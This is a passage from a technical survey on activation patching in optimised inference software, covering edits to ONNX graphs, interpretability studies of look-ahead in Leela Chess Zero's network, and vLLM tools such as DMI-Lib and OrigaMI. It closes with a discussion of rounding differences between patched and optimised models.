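The new operator can also prevent a fusion. Most of ONNX Runtime's transformer fusions need an exact match, so an extra multiplication may leave one layer with unfused attention while the other layers use a fused kernel. The edited and original models would then round differently even with a mask of ones. The safest baseline is therefore the edited graph with a mask of ones, run with the same settings as the ablation.

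To study the optimised graph itself, the researcher can first let ONNX Runtime optimise the graph and save it, then edit the saved file and load it with optimisations off. The fused attention operator stays in place, and the mask goes between it and the output projection. The saved file may contain ONNX Runtime's own operators, which ONNX's shape inference doesn't cover, so the researcher may have to enter the exposed tensor's type and shape by hand.

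TensorRT can also read ONNX files, but its compiled engines don't allow this kind of edit, so the mask has to go into the file before compilation. One build can still work for a whole sweep, though the extra operators may change which operations TensorRT fuses.

### When attention is already one operator

The edit above still works when the graph computes attention in a single operator, as long as the output projection is separate. But to patch attention weights, the researcher has to replace that operator with the steps it combines. In ONNX, these are two matrix products, a scaling, an addition for the attention mask, a softmax and some reshaping. The patch goes between the softmax and the second matrix product.

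The replacement must follow the original operator's conventions. Some operators take queries, keys and values as one tensor, and some use a different scale factor. With grouped-query attention, the replacement must copy each key and value for every head that shares them. If the original operator includes the output projection, the replacement must include it too.

If the PyTorch version of the model is available, it is easier to load it with eager attention and export it again, so that the fused operator never appears. However, a new export changes every attention layer and may omit later steps such as quantisation, while a manual replacement can be limited to one layer.

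### Leela as a list of operators

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. It outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chances of winning, drawing and losing.

The project's own software can convert its networks to ONNX, according to *Convert Official Weights* from the Python library lczerolens. The library then loads the file, infers the tensor shapes, and converts the graph to PyTorch with onnx2torch. The version of the code that does this also wraps the result in NNsight.

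The conversion turns every ONNX operator into its own PyTorch module and gives it a name from the graph. Ordinary hooks can therefore reach the output of every operator. The list printed in lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps* has the same names in each layer. For layer 12, the most useful ones are:

| Operator | What its output contains |
|---|---|
| `encoder12/mha/QK/scale` | Scaled products of queries and keys |
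| `encoder12/smolgen_weights` | Complete attention scores |
| `encoder12/mha/QK/softmax` | Attention weights |
| `encoder12/mha/QKV/matmul` | Head outputs, with a head axis |
| `encoder12/mha/out/reshape` | Head outputs side by side, ready for the output projection |
| `encoder12/mha/out/dense/w` | Layer output before the bias |
| `encoder12/ffn/dense1/sqrrelu/sqr` | Neuron activations |

The second row comes from smolgen, a small network unique to Leela that adds an extra term to the attention scores. The last row is the second step of the activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and then squares the result. Someone reimplementing Leela would have to write code for both, but the ONNX graph already includes them.

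In a newer version of the tutorial, lczerolens selects every softmax with the pattern `encoder\d+/mha/QK/softmax`. It uses TDHook, a library that attaches hooks to a PyTorch model and removes them afterwards. For one board, the result is 15 tensors of shape 1 × 24 × 64 × 64, so a researcher can select a head by its index on the second axis. The tutorial only reads the weights, but an ordinary hook can change them:

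```python
softmax = dict(net.named_modules())["encoder12/mha/QK/softmax"]

def hook(module, args, weights):          # batch x head x query x key
    weights = weights.clone()
    weights[:, 12, query_sq, key_sq] = 0  # one weight in head 12
    return weights

handle = softmax.register_forward_hook(hook)
```

Here, `net` is the converted PyTorch model. The next operator reads the changed attention weights, so the patch affects the rest of the run. Because a chess board always has 64 squares, storing the attention weights of all 15 layers takes only 6 MB, for about 1.5 million 32-bit numbers.

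### Does Leela look ahead?

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used such access to test whether Leela's network considers future moves within a single forward pass, without the engine's search. The researchers converted the official ONNX file with onnx2torch, adjusted the generated code by hand, and patched the result with NNsight. The original network takes the last eight board positions as input, so they also fine-tuned it to ignore the earlier ones, and the fine-tuned version was as strong as the original.

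The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles from the website Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

Each puzzle needed a corrupted version that differed by one small change, such as an extra pawn. The researchers kept only changes that reduced Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network. These changes should matter mainly to a network that does more than follow simple rules. The researchers then patched values from the corrupted board into the run on the original board and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

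Patching the residual stream one square at a time showed that the square where the third move ends was unusually important in the middle layers. In layer 10, patching it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the corrupted square and the squares where the first and third moves end, patching the most important remaining square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

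Next, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn. One head, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. They report that patching it reduced the log odds of winning by 0.49, which would take a probability from 50% to 38%. They describe the head as just as important for the choice of move.

This head often attends from the square where the first move ends to the square where the third move ends. In 29.8% of puzzles, that was the largest of its 4,096 attention weights. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, a drop that would take a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect, so the result is unlikely to be general damage from zero ablation. This comparison would be impossible with a fused kernel that stores no attention weights.

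A further experiment used heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a particular piece. There were 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except to the square it came from, so that the network could still evaluate the move itself. Across all three piece types, the intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with further moves to come. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

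The evidence for some form of look-ahead on these puzzles is strong, but the selection of puzzles limits how far it generalises. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the first two moves end on the same square, often because the player sacrifices a piece. In puzzles where they end on different squares, L12H12 mattered much less, and zeroing its 4,095 other weights did more damage than zeroing the one weight, so the head may do something different there.

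### The 2025 follow-up

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) separated these cases with a code that shows which moves end on the same square. In set 112, the first two moves end on one square and the third on another. In set 123, all three end on different squares. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 in set 112 but had a weaker effect in the other sets. Patching L11H10 and L11H13 had the strongest effects in set 111, where every move ends on the same square. No single head had a strong effect in sets 122 and 123.

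A ranking averaged over all the puzzles would therefore make L12H12 look like a general look-ahead head, although it mainly matters for one pattern of moves. Sets 122 and 123 may depend on several heads together, which patching one head at a time can miss.

The follow-up also found that, in most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the square where the fifth move ends had a noticeable effect, and that L12H12 was important for some fifth and seventh moves. The evidence for the seventh move is weaker. A classifier trained on the network's activations predicted where that move ends better than one trained on a random network's activations, but its accuracy was low.

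Cruz used another 609 puzzles to test whether Leela considers alternatives, whereas the first study tested only a single line of play. Corrupting the squares in one line often made the network choose the other. All the experiments took two days on an RTX 3070 Ti, a consumer graphics card, so patching single heads and operators in a small model doesn't require a large budget.

### Compared with rebuilding the model

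| | Rebuilt model | Traced PyTorch model | Edited ONNX file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | New code for attention | The model's own operations | The exported operators |
| Names of values | The same for every model | From the model's code | From the exporter |
| Work for a new architecture | An adapter | Little, if tracing succeeds | Finding the tensors again |
| Works without the PyTorch model | No | No | Yes |
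| Gradients | Yes | Yes | After conversion to PyTorch |

Patching operators is usually more faithful to the original model because it doesn't require rewriting the attention calculation, but fidelity still depends on where the graph runs. An edited ONNX file in ONNX Runtime can keep the deployed operators, including fused ones. Converting the file to PyTorch keeps the operator sequence but uses PyTorch's kernels, and a converter error could change the result. In the look-ahead study, manual adjustments and fine-tuning moved the network slightly further from the official version.

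For a single unusual model, editing the graph can take much less work than writing an adapter. Leela's graph is relatively easy to edit because its operators have descriptive names and its attention isn't fused. In many exported graphs, operators have names such as `MatMul_123`, so the researcher has to trace the connections by hand.

Rebuilding is better for experiments across many models, because code that refers to head 9 of layer 9 works on any supported model with few changes. An operator patch depends on names that may change with the next export. It also doesn't create values that the graph never computes, such as a separate residual stream for each receiving head. A researcher can add operators to compute these values, but adding them for every pair of heads amounts to rebuilding the attention layers inside the graph.

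## How much fine-grained access do serving engines allow?

Most tools for serving engines either read internal values without changing them or change only the residual stream. The main exception is OrigaMI, a research prototype from July 2026 that can overwrite head outputs while vLLM runs at close to full speed. It has no access point for single neurons, but a researcher can patch a neuron indirectly through the MLP's output.

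Reading a value is easier than changing it, because a tool can copy the value, let the model continue, and deliver the copy to the researcher later. To change a value, the tool must have the replacement ready before the next kernel runs. Reading alone is still useful for patching, because mean ablation needs averages over many prompts and cross-input patching needs values from another run.

### vLLM-Lens

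In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens, a vLLM plugin that can save the residual stream at chosen layers and add vectors to it. Any other hook requires editing the source code, according to the package page, *vLLM-lens*.

vLLM joins all current requests into one long tensor, so the vLLM-Lens plugin has to work out which rows belong to which request. It does this by reading vLLM's lists of request IDs and starting rows. If prompt A has 14 tokens and prompt B has 10, A fills rows 0 to 13 and B fills rows 14 to 23, so a change to B's fourth token goes to row 17. Each request can have its own operations, so patched and unpatched runs can share a batch.

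With tensor parallelism, every GPU has the same residual stream after the all-reduce. The plugin therefore saves it from one GPU but applies changes on all of them.

Although the plugin is meant for steering, it can also patch the residual stream. The researcher saves the stream on both prompts and adds the difference at one token:

```python
patch = SteeringVector(
    activations=clean_stream - corrupted_stream,  # one layer, one token
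    layer_indices=[20],
    scale=1.0,
    norm_match=False,
    position_indices=[13],                        # last of 14 tokens
)
```

*VERS* (2026) explains, in describing a steering hook, that vLLM keeps the residual stream as two tensors, a hidden state and a residual. Suppose one coordinate is 1 in the hidden state and 4 in the residual, so the stream's value is 5. A hook that adds 2 to either tensor correctly gives 7, but one that overwrites the hidden state with 7 gives 11, because the stream still includes the residual's 4.

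The developers timed vLLM-Lens on 1,000 completions from OPT-30B, an older model, while saving one layer's residual stream for every token. It was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without capture.

vLLM-Lens's developers note that they had optimised the plugin on the same computing cluster used for the comparison, which may favour it. The NNsight result is also out of date. In a provisional test, a development version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The plugin's clearest advantage is therefore on very large models. On four machines with four H100 GPUs each, it ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes.

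### DMI-Lib: reading inside the compiled graph

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a library that reads much more than the residual stream. It adds an operator called a HookPoint wherever the researcher wants to save a tensor. vLLM records this operator in its CUDA graphs along with the model's own kernels, so the operator still runs when the graphs are replayed, unlike Python hooks.

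1. At each HookPoint, a GPU kernel copies the tensor into a buffer reserved for the library. The model continues with the original tensor.
2. The kernel writes a short record of where the copy is and how long it is.
3. A CPU thread watches for these records and moves the copies to main memory in batches, while the GPU continues with the model.
4. The library matches each copy with its request, token positions and hook name, and can then store it in a database.

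If the GPU produces copies faster than its connection to the CPU can carry them, the buffer fills up. The library then pauses the model or skips some requests, depending on the user's choice.

DMI-Lib can save queries, keys, values, head outputs and MLP activations. With tensor parallelism, each GPU saves its own share, and the researcher joins the shares afterwards. Yu and colleagues list a hook called `post` inside the MLP for Qwen3 on vLLM, which should hold the neuron activations if it follows TransformerLens' naming. But Project DMX lists only MLP inputs and outputs for the standard vLLM preset. A researcher who needs neurons would therefore need to check the saved tensor's width and, if necessary, add a HookPoint, which takes two lines of code. Most hooks leave the model's output bit-identical, but a few prevent a fusion, which changes the rounding.

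The main speed test used 500 requests from real chatbot conversations on one H100, with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Every method saved seven tensors per layer and moved them to main memory. The table gives the overhead compared with running the same model without capture.

| Method | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% | 3.6% |
| PyTorch hooks | 34.0–59.8% | 46.9% |
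| NNsight | 54.1–71.2% | 62.3% |

These runs used Hugging Face Transformers, not a serving engine, and saved far more data than most patching experiments need. But PyTorch hooks still add substantial overhead when fewer are used. In a test with hook sets of different sizes, their overhead ranged from 27.6% to 300.2%, compared with 0.4% to 16.9% for DMI-Lib.

The operator and buffer account for most of the difference. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with Python callbacks, the overhead on Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.36% to 21.63% for reading the prompt and from 5.05% to 63.67% for generating a token.

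DMI-Lib can't patch anything, because a HookPoint always passes on the original tensor. The project's code repository, *DMI*, lists activation steering as future work.

### Tests on serving engines

Yu and colleagues also compared tools on live serving, with each tool saving the residual stream at every layer. On vLLM, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests per second.

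TensorRT-LLM has a debug interface that returns chosen internal tensors as extra outputs. With this interface in use, TensorRT-LLM took 9.3 milliseconds per token at one request per second on Qwen3-4B, compared with 4.5 for vLLM without capture. Yu and colleagues attribute the longer time to copying all the tensors to main memory at every step while the engine waits. The comparison is between two different engines, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the debug interface.

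vLLM Hook, a plugin from IBM, did much worse. At one request per second, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds instead of 12 to 34, and later tokens took five to eight times as long as on plain vLLM. The plugin copied each tensor while the model waited, and it prevented vLLM from using CUDA graphs.

IBM's own figures, in *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), look very different. Using the plugin to detect malicious instructions in a prompt raised the total time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds. Steering Phi-3-mini took about 2.7 seconds, roughly the same as running it without steering, while steering it in Hugging Face Transformers took 25.1 seconds. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the detector uses only selected heads, while Yu and colleagues saved the full residual stream at every layer.

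The comparison with DMI-Lib is also out of date. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from November 2026 that keeps CUDA graphs on by default and builds its capture and steering operations into them. The paper calls the remaining overhead small but gives no figure.

vLLM can now save hidden states without a plugin too, but only for prompt tokens. It does this through its code for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, this means loading a draft model, which takes memory from the key-value cache. In Project DMX's comparison on Qwen3-4B, DMI-Lib saved about 13 times as much data per token with 15 to 17 times less overhead.

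### Getting attention weights from a fused kernel

A fused kernel never stores the finished attention weights, so a serving tool has to turn fusion off, recalculate the weights, summarise them, or use a different kernel.

DMI-Lib can read attention weights only with eager attention, and saving them for every layer and head takes a lot of resources at scale. With 325 hooks, including those for attention weights, runs that only processed prompts took about seven or eight times as long (575% to 726% overhead). Discarding the data from some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test.

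This matters much less for a single short prompt. Yu and colleagues saved all the attention weights of Qwen3-0.6B on a 17-token indirect object prompt, which take up about 0.26 MB as 16-bit numbers. One head in layer 2 attended from repeated names to their first occurrence, like the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small. They didn't patch it, so its role in the model's answer is unknown.

vLLM Hook saves queries and keys, and then recalculates the attention weights after the run. A configuration file lists the heads to analyse. If only the last token's attention matters, the plugin can save just that token's query, along with the keys.

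*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) used a similar hook on a 35-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs. Each GPU saved the queries and keys of its own heads, and the researchers joined them afterwards. Because a token can't attend to later tokens, one pass over a finished text was enough to calculate the attention at every point where the model had started reasoning.

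Glassbox, a vLLM plugin from Red Hat, calculates summaries of attention without saving the weights themselves. As vLLM describes it, the plugin replaces the attention code with a version that first runs normal attention, then takes the queries and the cached keys and calculates the summaries from them. One summary measures how far a single pattern dominates a head's scores. It uses the singular values of the score table $S = QK^\top$, which an algorithm can find by repeatedly multiplying $S$ by a vector $v$. The plugin never has to build the table, because

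$$Sv = Q\,(K^{\top} v)$$

For 1,000 tokens and a head of width 128, the right-hand side takes 256,000 multiplications. Building the table would take 128 million.

Glassbox lets users choose which heads to monitor and how often, and its developers have run it on GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B. They introduced it in March 2026 without publishing overhead figures. Its summaries could help a researcher notice that a head behaves unusually, but most of them don't show which token attends to which, and a circuit analysis would need that information.

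### FlashInspect and OrigaMI

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies the fused kernel itself. The modified kernel, FlashInspect, returns the head output along with the attention weights above a chosen threshold. As it works through the tiles, it divides each token's exponential by the running sum to get a provisional weight, and saves the token if this weight exceeds the threshold. Provisional weights can only fall as the kernel adds more tokens, so the saved tokens include every token whose final weight is above the threshold.

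In the earlier example of fused attention, a query had weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, and the kernel processed two tokens per tile. With a threshold of 0.2, FlashInspect would work as follows:

| Token | Provisional weight | Saved? | Final weight | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 | Yes | 0.125 | No |
| 2 | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 | Yes | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
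| 4 | 0.25 / 2 = 0.125 | No | 0.125 | No |

A second kernel calculates the final weights and removes token 1. Since the weights sum to one, at most five tokens per query can reach a threshold of 0.2, so the list stays short even for long prompts.

On Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recalculating the attention weights. But the weights it returns are copies, like those that vLLM Hook recalculates, so changing them doesn't affect the head output. To change one attention weight, a researcher still needs eager attention or a kernel written for that purpose.

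OrigaMI is the larger system around FlashInspect. It lets developers insert GPU code at predefined points in vLLM's model to read or overwrite tensors. These points include the queries, keys and values, the input to the output projection (where the head outputs lie side by side), the attention layer's output and the MLP's output. The inserted code becomes part of the CUDA graph, and a table of ones and zeros shows which requests in the batch it should affect.

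Blum and colleagues tested nine existing steering and monitoring methods on four models with up to 123 billion parameters, each running on two or eight A100 GPUs. Throughput fell by an average of 1.84%. In a separate test, steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the time between tokens by 1.2% with OrigaMI, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. EasySteer, another steering tool for vLLM, did about as well as OrigaMI when it added a single vector inside the CUDA graph. More complex changes forced it to run part of the model from Python, which reduced throughput by up to 39%.

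None of these tests replaced one head's output with its value from another prompt. To do that, a researcher would have to write the earlier slice patch, which overwrites only that head's columns, as a small GPU kernel instead of a Python hook. The system also needs manual work for each new model architecture, and some access points prevent a fusion, which slows the model slightly.

Prefix caching can also interfere with patching. When two requests begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse the keys and values it stored for the first. A patched run and its baseline normally use the same prompt, so the baseline could reuse keys and values that the patch changed, or the patched run could reuse the baseline's and skip the token that the researcher wanted to patch. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different operations on requests that share a cached prefix, so the safest option is to turn prefix caching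 off.

### Combining tools

A researcher can zero- or mean-ablate a few heads without OrigaMI. For mean ablation, DMI-Lib can collect the heads' outputs over many prompts, and their averages can go into the weight edits described earlier. The edited model then runs in vLLM without hooks, at close to normal speed.

Patching a head at one token, or with its value from another prompt, requires changing the activation during the run. OrigaMI is the only one of these tools that combines direct access to head outputs with CUDA graphs. Without OrigaMI, a researcher can turn CUDA graphs off and use an ordinary PyTorch hook on the output projection. vLLM Hook v1 also allows such hooks, but only in eager mode, and its built-in steering changes only the hidden states of whole layers. Ko and Chen mention a community contribution that steers attention, but the demonstrations listed for version 1 don't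 include it.

Neurons can be patched at serving speed even without direct access to them. A tool can instead add the resulting change, $(\tilde a_i - a_i)\,w_i$, to the MLP's output, where $w_i$ is the neuron's output vector. For example, replacing an activation of 0.8 with 0.2 means adding $-0.6\,w_i$. This has the same effect as patching the neuron, apart from rounding. DMI-Lib can supply the two activations, and OrigaMI can add the vector. A steering tool such as vLLM-Lens can also add it, as long as it does so after that layer's MLP and before the next layer.

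This works for any number of neurons in one layer. If the patch covers several layers, changing the first layer alters the neuron activations in the later ones, so the differences saved in advance are no longer correct. For the same reason, the differences apply to a fixed prompt, not to text the model generates after the patch.

The method is less convenient for heads because the vector $(\tilde r^h - r^h)W_O^h$ must be added to the residual stream before the same layer's MLP. OrigaMI has an access point at the attention layer's output, where this can be done. A tool that adds vectors only after the whole layer would leave that MLP's input unpatched.

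The extra speed matters most for long generated answers and very large models. Many circuit studies use short prompts and need only the logits for the next token. A researcher can batch these prompts in eager mode, where patching a head takes a few lines of code.

### The tools compared

The overheads below come from different tests, mostly run by the developers of the faster tool, so they allow only a rough comparison.

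| Tool | What it can read | What it can change | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own extraction | Residual stream, prompt tokens only | Nothing | 15–17 times DMI-Lib's overhead |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Residual stream | About 20% slower than vLLM when saving one layer |
| DMI-Lib | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, head outputs, MLP activations | Nothing | 0.4–6.8% in Hugging Face; under 10% per token in vLLM at up to 16 requests per second |
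| vLLM Hook v1 | Hidden states, queries and keys; attention weights by recalculation | Hidden states of whole layers | "Small", without a figure |
| Glassbox | Summaries of attention | Nothing | Not published |
| TensorRT-LLM debug interface | Chosen internal tensors | Nothing | About twice vLLM's time per token |
| EasySteer | Nothing | Mainly the residual stream | Small for one vector; up to 39% lower throughput for complex changes |
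| OrigaMI | Layer inputs and outputs, queries, keys, values, head outputs, largest attention weights | All of these except attention weights | 1.84% lower throughput on average; 5.2% when reading attention weights |
| PyTorch hooks in eager mode | Module inputs and outputs, including head outputs and neurons | The same values | 34.0–59.8% with seven hooks per layer |

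## Does the patched model still compute what the optimised model computes?

A rebuilt or edited model normally computes the same function as the optimised one, apart from rounding differences. These are too small to hide a head with a large effect, but they can exceed the effect of a typical neuron. Quantisation and coding errors can change a model much more, so a researcher should compare the two models before assuming that a circuit found in one also exists in the other.

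### Where the differences come from

Fused and plain kernels often add numbers in different orders, which can change the result because computers round most of the numbers they calculate. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each addition rounds back down, but adding the two ones first gives 258.

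Many kernels limit this problem by keeping running sums in 32 bits. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) examined the instructions that such kernels run on an A100 and traced most of the error to rounding the result to 16 bits, although attention also had more error in the arithmetic itself. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) found larger errors in ordinary matrix products. With PyTorch's usual library, 4.5–11% of output values differed by more than 1% from a 32-bit reference, which the paper attributes to partial sums in BF16. The paper's own fused kernels had no errors that large, so the optimised program can be more accurate than the unoptimised one.

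Fusion also removes some roundings, because a value that is never written to memory doesn't have to fit into 16 bits. Suppose a kernel adds 1.003 to a value of 256 in the residual stream. The exact sum, 257.003, rounds to 258 in BF16. If the program first stores 1.003 in BF16, it becomes 1, and 256 + 1 rounds to 256. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports this effect in a fused kernel, where 18.4% of 75,776 values differed from PyTorch's by one BF16 step. Forcing the kernel to round at the same points as PyTorch fixed this.

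*Sol-H3* (2026), which describes an inference engine, reports that changing only how numbers were laid out in memory left every bit the same, while fusing arithmetic operations sometimes changed the result. Giving a tensor a head axis therefore leaves its values unchanged, but splitting one matrix product into three, as TransformerLens does for GPT-2, may change the rounding.

Replacing a specialised kernel with plain code can also introduce mistakes. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) compared a fused kernel with a plain PyTorch version of the same layer. Their outputs differed by a median of 0.077% in 32-bit precision and 0.38% in BF16. Leaving out one scale factor in the plain version produced a difference of 91.2%, but the layer's final internal states still agreed, so comparing only those states would not have revealed the bug.

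Results can also vary with batch size, because a runtime may choose different kernels for different tensor sizes. On two recent NVIDIA GPUs, vLLM by default uses its fused all-reduce only for tensors up to 64 MB, or roughly 8,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B in 16-bit precision. A prompt in a batch above that limit goes through different kernels, which may round differently. The clean and patched runs should use the same batch size and, if possible, the same prompts in the same order.

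### What DMI-Lib's hooks change

A hook can change the output even if it only reads a value. DMI-Lib has to write each tensor to memory in the model's own number format, which can split a fused kernel and add a rounding step. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing the output of Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM with and without each hook.

| Hook | Output in BF16 | Output in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Values, head outputs, attention layer output | Identical | Identical |
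| MLP input, `post` and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalisation and logits | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Different | Identical |
| Attention scores and weights | Impossible with fused attention | Impossible with fused attention |

In 32-bit precision, hooks on the residual stream also left the output identical. This is expected if the kernels calculate in 32 bits, because storing their results in 32 bits then loses no precision.

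The result for queries and keys is probably due to normalisation and position encoding, which Qwen3 applies to them but not to the values, according to PyTorch's list of kernels. A hook on the queries or keys can stop the compiler from fusing these operations.

The table is encouraging for slice patches, which act on the head outputs and neuron activations, but it covers only one small, unquantised model. If an engine fuses attention with quantisation, saving the full-precision head outputs would break that fusion and might change the result.

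### Folded and centred weights

A rebuilt model can also give the same predictions while its internal values mean something different. HookedTransformer, TransformerLens' older implementation, rewrote a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse. In version 3.0, the researcher must call `enable_compatibility_mode()` for this.

The first rewrite concerns normalisation. GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean from each token's vector, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by fixed weights $\gamma$ and adds a fixed bias $\beta$. If $n$ is the vector before the last two steps, and the next layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, then

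$$(n\odot\gamma + \beta)\,W + b \;=\; n\,(\Gamma W) + (\beta W + b)$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. Folding stores $\Gamma W$ and $\beta W + b$ as the new weights and bias. The next layer's result is the same apart from rounding, but a hook on the normalised input now returns $n$ instead of $n\odot\gamma+\beta$.

The default settings described in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* include three more changes:

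| Change | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Centre the weights that write to the residual stream | The logits | The stream and each component's contribution lose their mean |
| Centre the final matrix | Probabilities and logit differences | Every logit at a position shifts by the same amount |
| Fold value biases into the output bias | The layer's output | Values and head outputs lose a constant |

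Centring the residual stream is safe in GPT-2 because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. Centring amounts to deleting one direction from the stream, according to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py*. Llama and Qwen models use a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

Centring the final matrix affects experiments that measure a single logit. If a patch raises every logit by 1 in the original model, the logit of "Mary" stays the same in the centred one. The difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits is unchanged in both models.

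Folding value biases affects zero ablation. Attention weights sum to one, so a head's value bias $b_V^h$ always adds the same constant to its output. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* moves these constants into the layer's output bias:

$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h$$

In the toy layer from the start, suppose head 1's output of 2 includes a value bias of 0.5. Folding moves that bias into the layer's bias, so the head outputs 1.5 and the layer's bias rises from (0.5, 0) to (1, 2). The layer still returns (8.5, 5), but zeroing head 1 now gives (7, −1) instead of (6.5, −3), because the value bias still contributes through the layer's bias. Mean ablation and patching from another prompt give the same result in both versions, because the value bias cancels. Zero-ablation results from HookedTransformer may therefore differ from those in the original GPT-2 even if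 both programs are correct.

Compatibility mode also changes what some hooks return. For example, `hook_q_input` holds the residual stream before normalisation instead of after it, so the earlier edge patch, which normalised the new input before inserting it, would be wrong in this mode. The only way to turn the mode off is to reload the model, and TransformerLens warns against enabling it twice.

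TransformerLens' migration guide describes making weight processing optional as the biggest behavioural change in version 3. With the original weights, the bridge's default logits can match those of the Hugging Face model it wraps. Larson describes a test suite that compares each adapter's outputs with Hugging Face's. Folding is useful for measuring how much each component contributes directly to a logit, but patching doesn't require it.

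### Telling a bug from rounding

A small difference between two programs' outputs could come from a bug or from rounding, and its size doesn't show which. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends rerunning both programs in 64-bit precision. A 64-bit number has 29 more binary digits of precision than a 32-bit one, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of about 500 million. A difference that stays about the same size must come from a bug, such as a wrong constant or a missing step.

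The guide also gives typical limits for the largest difference between a TransformerLens model and the Hugging Face original:

| Precision and attention code | Normal difference |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, eager | Below 0.00005 |
| 32-bit, PyTorch's built-in attention function | Below 0.0005 |
| BF16, eager | Below 0.01 |

In 32-bit eager mode, a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. This limit comes from the project's experience, so larger or unusual models may need a different one.

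To find a bug, the guide suggests the following steps:

1. Run both models in 32-bit precision with eager attention, original weights and dropout off.
2. Start with a single token, then try 5 to 10 tokens, and then longer prompts.
3. Compare the embeddings and each layer's output, and find the first place where they disagree.
4. Compare the parts of that layer. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, for example, the code may use the wrong number of key-value heads.

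Most fused attention kernels and quantised engines can't run in 64-bit precision, so a 64-bit test usually can't include the deployed program. The researcher can run the original weights in 64-bit PyTorch as a reference. If the optimised program's outputs differ from this reference by about as much as ordinary BF16 code's outputs do, rounding plausibly explains the difference.

### When small differences matter

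GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 3.56 on the indirect object task. If patching a head changes this by 0.5, the effect is 50 times the normal BF16 difference between two programs, which is 0.01, so rounding is very unlikely to explain it. Effects on single neurons are often much smaller. If all 36,864 neurons contributed equally to the 3.56, each would contribute only 0.0001, a hundredth of the normal BF16 difference. Real effects are less even, but this suggests using 32-bit precision for a neuron sweep and treating the ranking of the weakest neurons as unreliable.

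These limits apply to differences between programs. An ablation score compares two runs of the same program, and the rounding in both runs is identical up to the patched layer, so an effect can be measurable even when it is smaller than the difference between the programs. For example, *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* compared clean and perturbed runs only within the 32-bit version, because its smallest perturbation, 0.1%, was less than the served kernel's rounding error.

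Low precision can also erase a patch. Between 64 and 128, BF16 values are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.2 to a residual stream value of 100 changes nothing. *Sol-H3* found that small weight updates could also disappear when the engine stored the edited weights in BF16, even if it had calculated them in 32 bits. If a mean ablation makes a small change to a bias, that bias should therefore stay in 32 bits if the runtime allows it.

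The outputs of ordinary and serving code can differ by only a small absolute amount. In a user's post on vLLM's forum, *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, the log-probabilities from vLLM and Hugging Face differed by 0.001 to 0.002. The post gives only a few examples from one user, but these differences are much smaller than the effect of an important head.

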